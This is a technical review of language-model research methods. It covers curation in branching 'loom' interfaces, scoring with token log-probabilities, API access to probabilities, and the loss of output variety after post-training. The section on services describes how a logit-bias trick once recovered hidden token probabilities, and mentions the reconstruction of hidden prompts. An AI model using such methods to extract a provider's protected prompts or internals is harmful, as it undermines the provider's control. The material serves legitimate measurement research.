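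*Narrative Studio* (2025) automates part of the exploration for fiction. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly expands the branches that have scored well so far, on criteria the user can set. It also keeps a record of the story's characters and other important elements to keep branches consistent.

### What user studies have found

No controlled study appears to have tested Loom or its direct successors. Reynolds and McDonell had only five beta users, and Spinner and colleagues' user study was qualitative. The best evidence comes from studies of other ways to display many outputs.

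Reif and colleagues compared a plain list with GROVE, their program that merges outputs into a single graph. Each output is a path through the graph, and paths meet at shared phrases and separate where the text differs. Participants acted as game designers and used both displays to study descriptions of monsters and places.

| Task | People analysed | More accurate display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
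| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

The graph therefore helped people judge variety, while the list was better for details. The first two results are less certain because some participants ran out of time, and the researchers left out 11 of 47 people from one analysis and 18 of 44 from the other. In the variety task, the researchers also assumed that the set with the higher temperature was more varied. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so this assumption may not always have held in a small sample.

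While designing GROVE, Reif and colleagues tried a tree display and rejected it. It clearly showed which outputs began alike, but not which ones diverged and later returned to the same phrases. Looms have the same weakness. Two branches that split in the first line can look like different stories even if both end with the same speech.

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues also used a plain list for comparison. Participants used 10 responses to write an email and 50 to choose between two models. Reif and colleagues take the study as evidence that marking what outputs have in common helps people understand them. A Loom user can get some of this benefit by searching the tree for a phrase that seems to recur.

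### How the user's choices enter the text

A user who chooses among continuations helps to write the finished branch, even though it reads like something the model wrote. These choices can have a large effect on the text even if the user types nothing after the prompt.

Suppose the model writes a passage x with probability p(x), and the user picks one of n independent continuations. The user can pick x only if it appears among them, and the chance of this is at most n × p(x). Choosing can therefore make a passage up to n times as likely. After k choices the limit is nᵏ, or in bits:

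maximum selection = k × log₂ n

A user who chooses one of eight continuations five times adds at most 5 × 3 = 15 bits, so the final text can be up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as likely as it would be without choosing. A user who picks at random adds no bits.

A user might find it interesting when a character seems to know it is in a story. If each passage has a 10% chance of hinting at this, five passages in a row would all contain a hint about once in 100,000 attempts. If the user sees eight continuations each time and picks one with a hint whenever possible, the chance rises to 6%, or about one in 17. The real chance would probably be higher, because each hint in the text makes another more likely.

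Users often choose from far more than eight continuations. In *AI Fan Fiction or: Barry by Terry Pratchett* (2020), someone writing a story with GPT-3 estimates going through 60 to 120 suggestions for each decision near the end, which is up to six or seven bits per decision. The writer says this was mainly to steer the story in a particular direction, and that the suggestions were not all bad.

Typing a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits, more than choosing among eight branches three times. Automatic selection also adds bits, but they come from the judging model's preferences instead of the user's. If textile's auto-loom offers three branches in each round, 25 rounds can add up to 40 bits.

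*Language Ex Machina* shows why this matters for alignment research. Code-davinci-002, a GPT-3-era model trained on code, wrote the essay from a heading and a single punctuation mark. Its human editor says it was made "with curation on Loom, and occasional small interventions and edits by me". Without that note, readers could easily assume the model wrote it without human selection or editing. The editor also says that generating the essay's many branches helped form ideas central to *Simulators*, Janus's series on language models as simulators. Curated text is a good source of ideas, but researchers need unselected samples to support claims about what the model tends to write.

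### Logging choices and rerunning without them

The saved tree is the basis of a good record. Users of textile can export either the full tree or only the current branch, but the branch alone omits the continuations they rejected. Deleting bad continuations also removes them from the record, so it is better to archive them, which the original Loom allows.

A tree does not explain why the user preferred one branch, so they should write down the reason at the time. A short log is enough:

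```
Choice  Seen  Max. bits  Reason                  Edit
1       8     3.0        clearest objection      none
2       8     3.0        did not repeat point 1  "Cox model" to "t-test"
3       24    4.6        sounded more hostile    none
Total         10.6       plus one edit
```

The "Seen" column should include every continuation the user generated at that point, even if they pressed the button more than once or explored several branches in depth before returning to one. In this log, the reason for the third choice shows that the user selected for hostility, so they can't cite the finished text as evidence that base models write hostile reviews.

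To test such a finding, the user should start again from the original prompt:

1. Write down what would count as a hostile review, precisely enough for another person to apply it.
2. Decide on the number of samples and their length in advance, for example 200 continuations of 300 tokens.
3. Generate them at temperature 1 without truncation, and do not choose, edit or replace any.
4. Ask someone who does not know what result to expect to count the hostile ones.
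5. Do the same with a comparison prompt, such as one in which the reviewer found the conclusion convincing.

If the behaviour turns out to be rare, the saved tree can help show where it came from. The user generates 200 new continuations from each point along the chosen branch. Suppose 2% are hostile from the original prompt, 3% after the first choice, 4% after the second and 60% after the third. The third passage then accounts for most of the increase. The 60% is still a valid result for how the model continues a review that has already turned hostile, so any report of it should include the full text up to that point.

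## Measuring token probabilities

Drawing 200 samples shows roughly how often a model writes a hostile review. For a word or short phrase, a researcher can instead read the probability from the model, which is more exact and also works for rare text. A phrase with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear in 50,000 samples, but a single run of the model gives its probability.

### The units

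A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that it is 0 for a certainty and negative for anything else, so values closer to 0 mean more likely tokens. The probability of a long string is a product of many small numbers, which soon becomes too small to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead.

Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed and usually in base 2, −log₂ p, which gives a result in bits. The outcome of a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit. For a string of three tokens, the values might be:

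| | Probability | Log-probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| Second token | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.32 |
| Third token | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Whole string | 0.09 | −2.41 | 3.47 |

Perplexity converts the average surprisal per token back into a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens) = 2^(3.47 / 3) = 2.23

The inverse of this number is 0.45, the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which some researchers use as a confidence score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) calculates this score over the answer's tokens alone and, for comparison, over the model's whole output. Formatting and a longer explanation made up four-fifths of that output. Brackets and field names are easy to predict, so the whole-output score can be high even when the answer is a guess.

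Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. If another model splits the same string into six tokens and also gives it 3.47 bits in total, its perplexity is 1.49, although it predicted the string no better. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total bits by the length of the text in bytes. In plain English text each character takes one byte, so if the string has 16 characters, both models get 3.47 / 16 = 0.22 bits per byte.

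Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the next token is known. It is the average surprisal over all the possible tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

QSTN's *Guide*, which describes a program for giving surveys to language models, gives an example in which a small base model answers a multiple-choice question about how it would spend a quiet afternoon. The four options, A to D, have probabilities of 0.658, 0.227, 0.054 and 0.061. Their entropy is 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely.

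### Comparing answers step by step

To score a fixed string, a program adds it to the end of the context and runs the model over the whole text. At each position in the string, the program reads the probability the model assigns to the string's next token, even if the model would probably have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *JET* (2026) uses it to choose between candidate answers, and computes each probability over the full vocabulary with no sampling, truncation or temperature adjustment.

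Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the referee in the sleep study example would accept or reject the paper. The procedure is:

1. Fix the context. Every comparison should use the same text up to the same point, such as "Recommendation:" with no space after it.
2. Score each answer, including the space at its start.
3. Add up the different spellings of each answer. None of the strings may be the beginning of another, or the total will count some text twice.
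4. Divide each total by the sum of the totals, so that the results add up to one. Keep a record of the sum.
5. Repeat with paraphrases of the prompt and with the options in a different order, and report the spread as well as the average.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Capitalised | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.30 |
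| Normalised | 58% | 42% |

The most likely single string is "accept", but rejection is more likely than acceptance once both spellings are counted. The two answers together hold 0.72 of the probability, and much of the rest may belong to a third answer, "major revisions". The 58% is therefore rejection's share of the first two answers, not the probability that the referee rejects the paper. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) likewise describes its own two-way scores as relative preferences between two fixed candidates.

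The recorded sum of the raw letter probabilities shows whether the model was answering the question. In the QSTN survey, the base model first continued the bare question with a sentence about percentages, then wrote "A" when the prompt ended with "Answer: (". However, the code that produces the four probabilities appears to use the prompt without that ending. The published values add up to one, so a reader can't tell whether the letters had most of the model's probability or only a tiny part of it.

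The order of the options needs its own control. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asks a question with K options K times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. It then combines the results, which cancels a general preference for, say, option A.

Without such controls, the effect can be large. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate symptoms from 189 interviews. In one format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Ratings given as digits distinguished people with depression from those without it better than letters in either order. Lin also found that setups whose ratings agreed across different wordings tended to be more accurate,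 so step 5 can reveal a fragile prompt even when the right answers are unknown.

### How the scores go wrong

**Token boundaries.** If a prompt stops in the middle of a token, the model may give the obvious continuation a very low probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, ended a prompt for a small Llama model with "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. Its tokenizer always encodes "processing" after a space as one token, so the split into "process", "in" and "g" never appeared in training. The pieces "process" and "in" are therefore evidence that the next letter is not "g". The model gave the full phrase about 30 million times less probability when it was split this way than when it was encoded normally.

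This is also why a prompt should not end with a space. In English, ending on a complete word with no space avoids the problem. This doesn't work in Chinese, where 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, or in code, where several punctuation marks often share a token. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the first part of the repetition. When that part ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 94% of the time in Chinese and 88% in code. When it ended inside a token, those rates fell to 15% and 5%, and larger models were no better.

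For scoring, the simplest check is to tokenize the context and answer separately and then together. If the tokens differ, the researcher should move the boundary back until they match. For generating text, token healing removes the prompt's last token and makes the model write something that matches it. This raised accuracy to 99% in Chinese but only 83% in German. ByteSampler, the method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), accounts for all valid token sequences that could cover the prompt. It reached 100% in all three tests and needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt.

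Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens reduces this effect but can favour longer answers instead. Suppose "puddle" is one token with a probability of 0.05, and "whirlpool bath" is four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9. "Puddle" has the higher total probability, 0.05 to 0.009, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher geometric mean, 0.31 to 0.05, because its later tokens are easy to guess after the first. The total probability is the correct measure of how often the model would write each string.

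**Synonyms.** *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) includes a question about what someone should use to submerge themselves in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. In the same paper, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

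Their solution is to divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". The ratio shows how much the question raised the answer's probability, so an unusual wording is no longer a disadvantage. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Total probability | Average per token | Ratio to neutral text |
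|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Science with a fact book (OpenBookQA) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The ratio did best on most of the tests in the study, but each of the three methods did best in at least one row here. If a researcher tries all three and reports only the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. The ratio also doesn't measure what a model tends to write, because an answer can have a high ratio and still almost never appear.

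*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted synonyms can't change which answer wins if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two answers. In the referee example, the gap is 0.12 and the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.28, so missed wordings such as "not suitable for publication" could change the result.

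Many tests score only the first token of the reply, usually a letter, but a chat model can go on to write a different answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One Gemma model scored 30.2% by its first tokens and 50.8% by its written answers, whereas a Mistral model scored about 53% both ways. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores were also more sensitive to the prompt's format, and questioned their use, especially on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. These were small models, and newer ones may follow the format better. Sampling about 50 complete answers is still a useful way to check that their proportions roughly match the scores.

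### Detecting when reasoning has finished

The probability of a fixed phrase can also show what stage a text has reached. Reynolds and McDonell's program used this to decide when to insert "Thus, the correct answer is" into GPT-3's reasoning.

Suppose the phrase has a probability of one in a billion after the first sentence of the reasoning, one in ten million after the second, one in 5,000 after the third and one in 200,000 after the fourth. The phrase is unlikely even at its peak, because there are many other ways to introduce an answer, so only the comparison between positions is informative. The program can't identify the peak until the probability has fallen, so it has to generate the fourth sentence, go back to the end of the third, and insert the phrase there. Scoring only at the ends of sentences saves a lot of computation and avoids cutting a word in half.

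A peak means that the text looks ready for a conclusion, but the reasoning may still be wrong, since a bad argument can sound as finished as a good one.

### The coin-flip experiment

Reading probabilities can also reveal what post-training changed in unexpected places. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The message says that the user is flipping the coin, then breaks off at "it came up". The next word is still part of the user's message, so the model is predicting what the user will report.

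One task in each pair was among those Claude had most preferred in earlier tests, such as a simple mathematics problem. The other was among those it had least preferred, such as a request for help causing mass harm. There were five tasks of each kind, and pairing them in every combination, with heads and tails assigned both ways, gave 50 variants.

In Marks and colleagues' printed example, 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's continuations gave the outcome that led to the preferred task, and 1% gave the other outcome. Excluding the 11% that gave other text, the normalised probability of the preferred outcome is about 99%. Across the 50 variants, the model gave the preferred outcome a normalised probability well above 50%, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

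Swapping heads and tails rules out a preference for the word "heads", and the base model's results suggest that nothing in the wording favours one side. The experiment is good evidence that post-training changed Claude's predictions even outside the Assistant's replies, but it does not show that the model was trying to avoid a task. A biased prediction of the user's next word could come from a preference of the whole model or from the Assistant's traits affecting other text. This distinction matters for the simulator and persona theories.

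The original result covered one private model, but Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 13 pairs of open base and chat models. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, and varied the order of the tasks and which one went with heads, for a total of 400 prompts. To score the answers, Nguyen added the probabilities of several spellings of "heads" and "tails", which together typically held about 91% of the probability.

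The base models stayed close to 50%, apart from a mild lean in the largest Qwen2.5 model. Most of the chat models leaned towards the harmless task, and larger ones usually leaned further. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model gave the harmless outcome a probability of just over 80%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave it only about 54%. One small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way, and Nguyen could not explain why.

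The lean seems to follow the Assistant's preferences rather than beliefs about users that the models learned in post-training. Nguyen argues that such beliefs would push the predictions in the opposite direction, because safety training contains many harmful requests. Further training on bad advice, such as tips for risky investments, also reduced or reversed the lean, even though the users in that data made only ordinary requests. The harmful tasks that a model rejected most strongly when asked directly tended to produce the largest lean.

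In the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo, the lean appeared during preference training, which raised the harmless outcome from about 55% to 70%. The earlier training on demonstrations had hardly changed the base model's result. The reasoning version went through the same kinds of training but never developed the lean. Its preference data compared stronger and weaker reasoning, while the chat version's data compared replies to users, so the content of the comparisons probably matters more than the method. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and Nguyen did not test whether the lean remains when the text is not a conversation with an assistant.

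Chat models can show a similar bias when they answer as themselves. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to choose between activities at random. The correlation between its choices and its separately measured preferences was 0.82, but fell to 0.14 when it could use a tool that returned a fair coin flip.

### Which services return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs a base model on their own computer can read all its token probabilities, but online services return only some or none. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and several open families such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

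| Developer | What users have found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 return them with reasoning turned off, though requests for several alternatives per token have failed on some models |
| Google | The Vertex AI cloud service returns them for Gemini models, but the newer Interactions interface lacks the settings |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 did not return them |

The OpenAI row comes from users' tests in a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where the results varied from post to post. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log probabilities disappear when the model has to answer in a fixed data format. A user also reported the gap in Google's newer interface, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. The information on Claude comes from *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, and may not apply to later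 versions of Claude.

In its error message, OpenAI says only that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Secrecy is a plausible motive for restricting log-probabilities in general. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and to work out parts of a model's internal structure, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did with OpenAI's models.

Even a short list of top tokens used to reveal more than it seemed to. Some services let users add a bias b to a token's score, which could push any token into the list. If the token then appeared with probability q, its original probability was:

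p = q / (q + eᵇ(1 − q))

If a token's probability q is 0.5 after a bias of 10, its probability p before the bias is about 0.000045. A user could recover the whole distribution by repeating this for every token. OpenAI stopped this by returning the probabilities from before the bias, according to *llm api probs*, an article on the method.

For reasoning models, the numbers would also be easy to misread. If r is the reasoning that the model writes first, then:

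p(answer | question) = Σ_r p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the log-probability of its final answer measures only how likely that answer is given the reasoning in that run. A model might reason its way to "yes" in 60% of runs and to "no" in 40%, yet give its answer a probability near 1 every time. To estimate the 60%, you would have to run the model repeatedly and count the answers.

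Token probabilities from online services also vary between identical requests, partly because the requests are processed alongside those of other users and partly because the hardware varies. The model itself can change too. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a change as small as one step of further training by sending the letter "x" several times and comparing the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token. At GPT-4.1's prices, doing this every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, so a researcher can easily run the check before and after an experiment.

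If an answer is missing from a list of the 20 most likely tokens, its probability can be no higher than that of the last token listed. If a service returns no probabilities at all, researchers have to estimate them by sampling. About 400 samples are enough to measure a probability near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

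## Comparing variety in base and chat models

A chat model usually gives much the same answer each time it is asked a question, even at a temperature of 1. A base model's continuations of one prompt can differ in topic, genre and conclusion. When a model's outputs narrow sharply, researchers call it mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model with a similar problem. One prompter's observations in 2022 popularized the term for language models, and later studies measured the effect in models whose training is public.

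### Janus and text-davinci-002

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus compared two models that OpenAI offered at the time. One was davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The other was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. (It is not the same as davinci-002, the base model that OpenAI released in 2023.)

Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at a temperature of 1. It nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave most of the tokens in these replies a very high probability, often above 99%. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" Davinci's continuations were far more varied.

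Janus first suspected that the training data contained many tactful replies to controversial questions, which the model was repeating. Other cases fit this explanation less well. One prompt began a story about a lawyer for Google's chatbot LaMDA, written in the style of the forum 4chan. In the model's continuations, the narrator kept leaving soon after the story started, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on stories like that.

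Random numbers gave the clearest example. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. People are bad at choosing random numbers, so a good prediction of a person's answer would be uneven too. Janus therefore tried prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die, but text-davinci-002 still leaned heavily towards one number. It did produce a fairly flat distribution when the prompt imitated a Python session.

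Janus also edited the replies partway through and let the model continue. After one edit, the text about bugs said that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The next sentences fitted this change, but the last one was word for word the same as before, and left it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperatures. Some edits led to different endings, including in a reply that bugs are probably real.

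Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the replies soon became nonsense, but they stayed close to the usual wording until the first nonsensical token.

### The correction and the follow-up

Janus's original title blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 19 November 2022, Janus reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Janus had talked about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected.

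Replies to the update cite OpenAI's description of the training, which says the company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. According to one reply, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that those outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If one of those earlier models was trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied its habits. The correction therefore rules out RLHF as the last training step, but RLHF could still have influenced the model indirectly.

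OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, allowed a more direct test of RLHF's effect. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes it as a true RLHF model. Researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, tested it in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). The new model did not collapse onto 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

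They also gave davinci the story about the lawyer, at a temperature of 0.3. A character left in six of the ten continuations, and three of the other continuations became repetitive. The early departure was therefore at least partly due to the story itself, so it is poor evidence of what post-training had done.

The Conjecture researchers suggest that RLHF may even protect variety, because it normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. But someone replying to their post points out that the entropy of single tokens can miss sameness in whole texts. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Janus about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its continuation of any story eventually reached a wedding party. Suppose such a model has four equally likely wordings at each of 50 points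 in a story that always ends with a wedding. The wording then has 50 × 2 = 100 bits of entropy, even though the ending has zero.

Neither post established the cause, because outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used or, with certainty, which base model it had started from. Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci but thought text-davinci-002 was probably built from code-davinci-002. The Conjecture researchers added code-davinci-002 only after readers told them the same.

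### Random numbers, games and poems from one base model

West and Potts avoided much of this uncertainty by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The others were Tülu 3 after training on demonstrations, after preference training, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning. West and Potts tested each model at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

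In one test, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even. All the post-trained models gave 7 far too often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from an even distribution, the post-trained models scored roughly ten or more times as high as the base models. But 7 was the base models' most common answer too, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency.

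When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the totals became more even, partly because the post-trained models avoided repeating numbers. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet having no repeats was the most common result for every post-trained model. The base models most often had three repeats, as real random draws do.

The games tested whether predictability has a cost. In rock paper scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read its probabilities. The program always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. If a model plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, the program plays paper, winning 50% of rounds and losing 25%. The model's net score, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, is then −25. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding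 place and the program searched the likeliest one. The net scores for the 70-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after demonstrations | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, complete | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Most of Tülu's loss came from demonstrations and preference training, and the final reinforcement learning changed little. All the post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are. An opponent who can read the model's probabilities is a worst case, though, and an ordinary player would need many rounds to exploit the same habits.

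In the last test, people compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the complete Tülu model, all at 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics. In separate sets of comparisons, readers chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. A base model poem won for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness. On overall preference, Tülu won twice and the other two models once each. If all 15 poems on a topic were equally likely to win, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning for originality on all four topics, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on very few poems.

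The poems about coffee show the difference clearly. All five by Llama-Instruct open with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The most original poem, by the base model, opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine".

### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

Temperature flattens the probabilities a model has now, but the sensible alternatives may have become so unlikely that nonsense catches up with them first. Suppose a chat model gives its usual token a probability of 99%. Ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%. Raising the temperature has this effect:

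| Temperature | Usual token | Sensible alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 90.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 1.9 | 38.6% | 10.2% | 51.2% |

No temperature gives the sensible alternatives more than about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce what Janus saw at 1.4 and 1.9.

Truncation could remove the unsuitable tokens, and a high temperature would then help at this position. But it would do damage at positions where a token has a probability of 99% because nothing else is correct, as with the second half of a long word. *Mysteries of mode collapse* argues that any rule that lowers very high probabilities has this problem, because applying it only in the right places would require knowing what the text means.

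West and Potts tested the temperature explanation with the smaller models. They raised each post-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the extra entropy came from invalid answers.

Asking for variety works somewhat better. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character. Post-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote more varied stories when asked for several different ones in one reply, but these were still less varied than the base models' stories. The gap widened with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger post-trained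 models generally wrote less varied ones.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures the loss after every stage of training, using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. The 15 tasks include mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions on which people hold different values. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 outputs and used a separate model to turn each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Variety is then one minus the average similarity between pairs:

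D = 1 − average of cos(θ_ij)

where θ_ij is the angle between the vectors of outputs i and j. D is 0 if all the outputs mean the same thing, as far as the separate model can tell. On average it was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished reasoning model and 0.11 for the finished instruction-following model. The table shows how each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's:

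| Version | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction-following | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two fully post-trained versions went through the same three kinds of training on different data, and they lost their variety at different stages. The reasoning version's demonstrations came from just two models, while the instruction-following version's came from more sources. This suggests that the data matters, but the comparison is imperfect because training on the instruction-following demonstrations started from the reasoning model after its first stage. The broader data therefore brought some variety back.

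In the reasoning model's stories, variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure that counts distinct phrases, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This supports the objection to the Conjecture experiment, since a measure based on wording alone would have shown these stories becoming more varied.

The researchers also checked whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more alike. They made the reasoning model skip this step and concluded that variety did not recover on any task. But their detailed results show that variety in summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and that it also rose for two kinds of news summary. Much of the extra variety in the Reddit summaries may come from bad summaries, because the share that another model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. On the other 12 tasks, variety stayed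 far below the base model's.

### Fewer errors or narrower answers

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and a chat model gives the correct one 16 times, the chat model is better. To separate the loss due to fewer wrong answers from real narrowing, the researchers measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all outputs and once across only the correct ones. If variety falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct answers, about 60% of the loss is real narrowing.

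| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following exact format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The detailed results imply a higher share for MBPP, about 65% for the reasoning model, but they still show that narrowing is large on IFEval and small on HumanEval.

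Repeated sampling is less useful when a model's answers vary less. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt, but taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy to 80%. The reasoning model was right 93% of the time, and the same method added only 0.4 percentage points.

The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept most of their variety, but they improved little on many tasks. On GSM8K they scored between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's score. One model that trained longer on code went from solving under 2% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt to solving 67%. Its overall variety there rose slightly, but variety among its correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07. The average of 93% is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model much better without reducing its variety.

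Stories have no correct answer, so a loss of variety is harder to excuse, but the quality gain was large. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as the judge, preferred the finished reasoning and instruction-following models to the base model in 97.3% of comparisons. It is itself a chat model and may favour the style it was trained to write, though the human readers of the poems also found the post-trained models more pleasant. More importantly, each comparison covers only one story from each model, so a model that wrote the same excellent story every time could win them all. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on gwern.net, argues that the problem persists partly because individual outputs look better and the sameness shows only across many of them.

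### Which causes are established

The best-supported cause is narrow demonstration data. Springer and colleagues tested this directly by training models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics.

They also reduced the loss of variety with a different training method. During pretraining, their models learned to write short tags for topic, place and people before each passage. Post-training then taught the models how to write a reply that fits its tags, but not which tags to choose. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned model, with almost no change in average benchmark accuracy. Post-training can therefore improve replies while keeping most of their variety, although this method also requires changes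 to pretraining.

Part of the sameness may come from the base model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 outputs were already very similar after training on demonstrations, and that certain prompts made base models converge on the same outputs. It attributes this to post-training revealing and amplifying existing patterns, which fits the base models' lean towards 7. But revealing them cannot explain everything, because the number of topics in the training stories changed the result.

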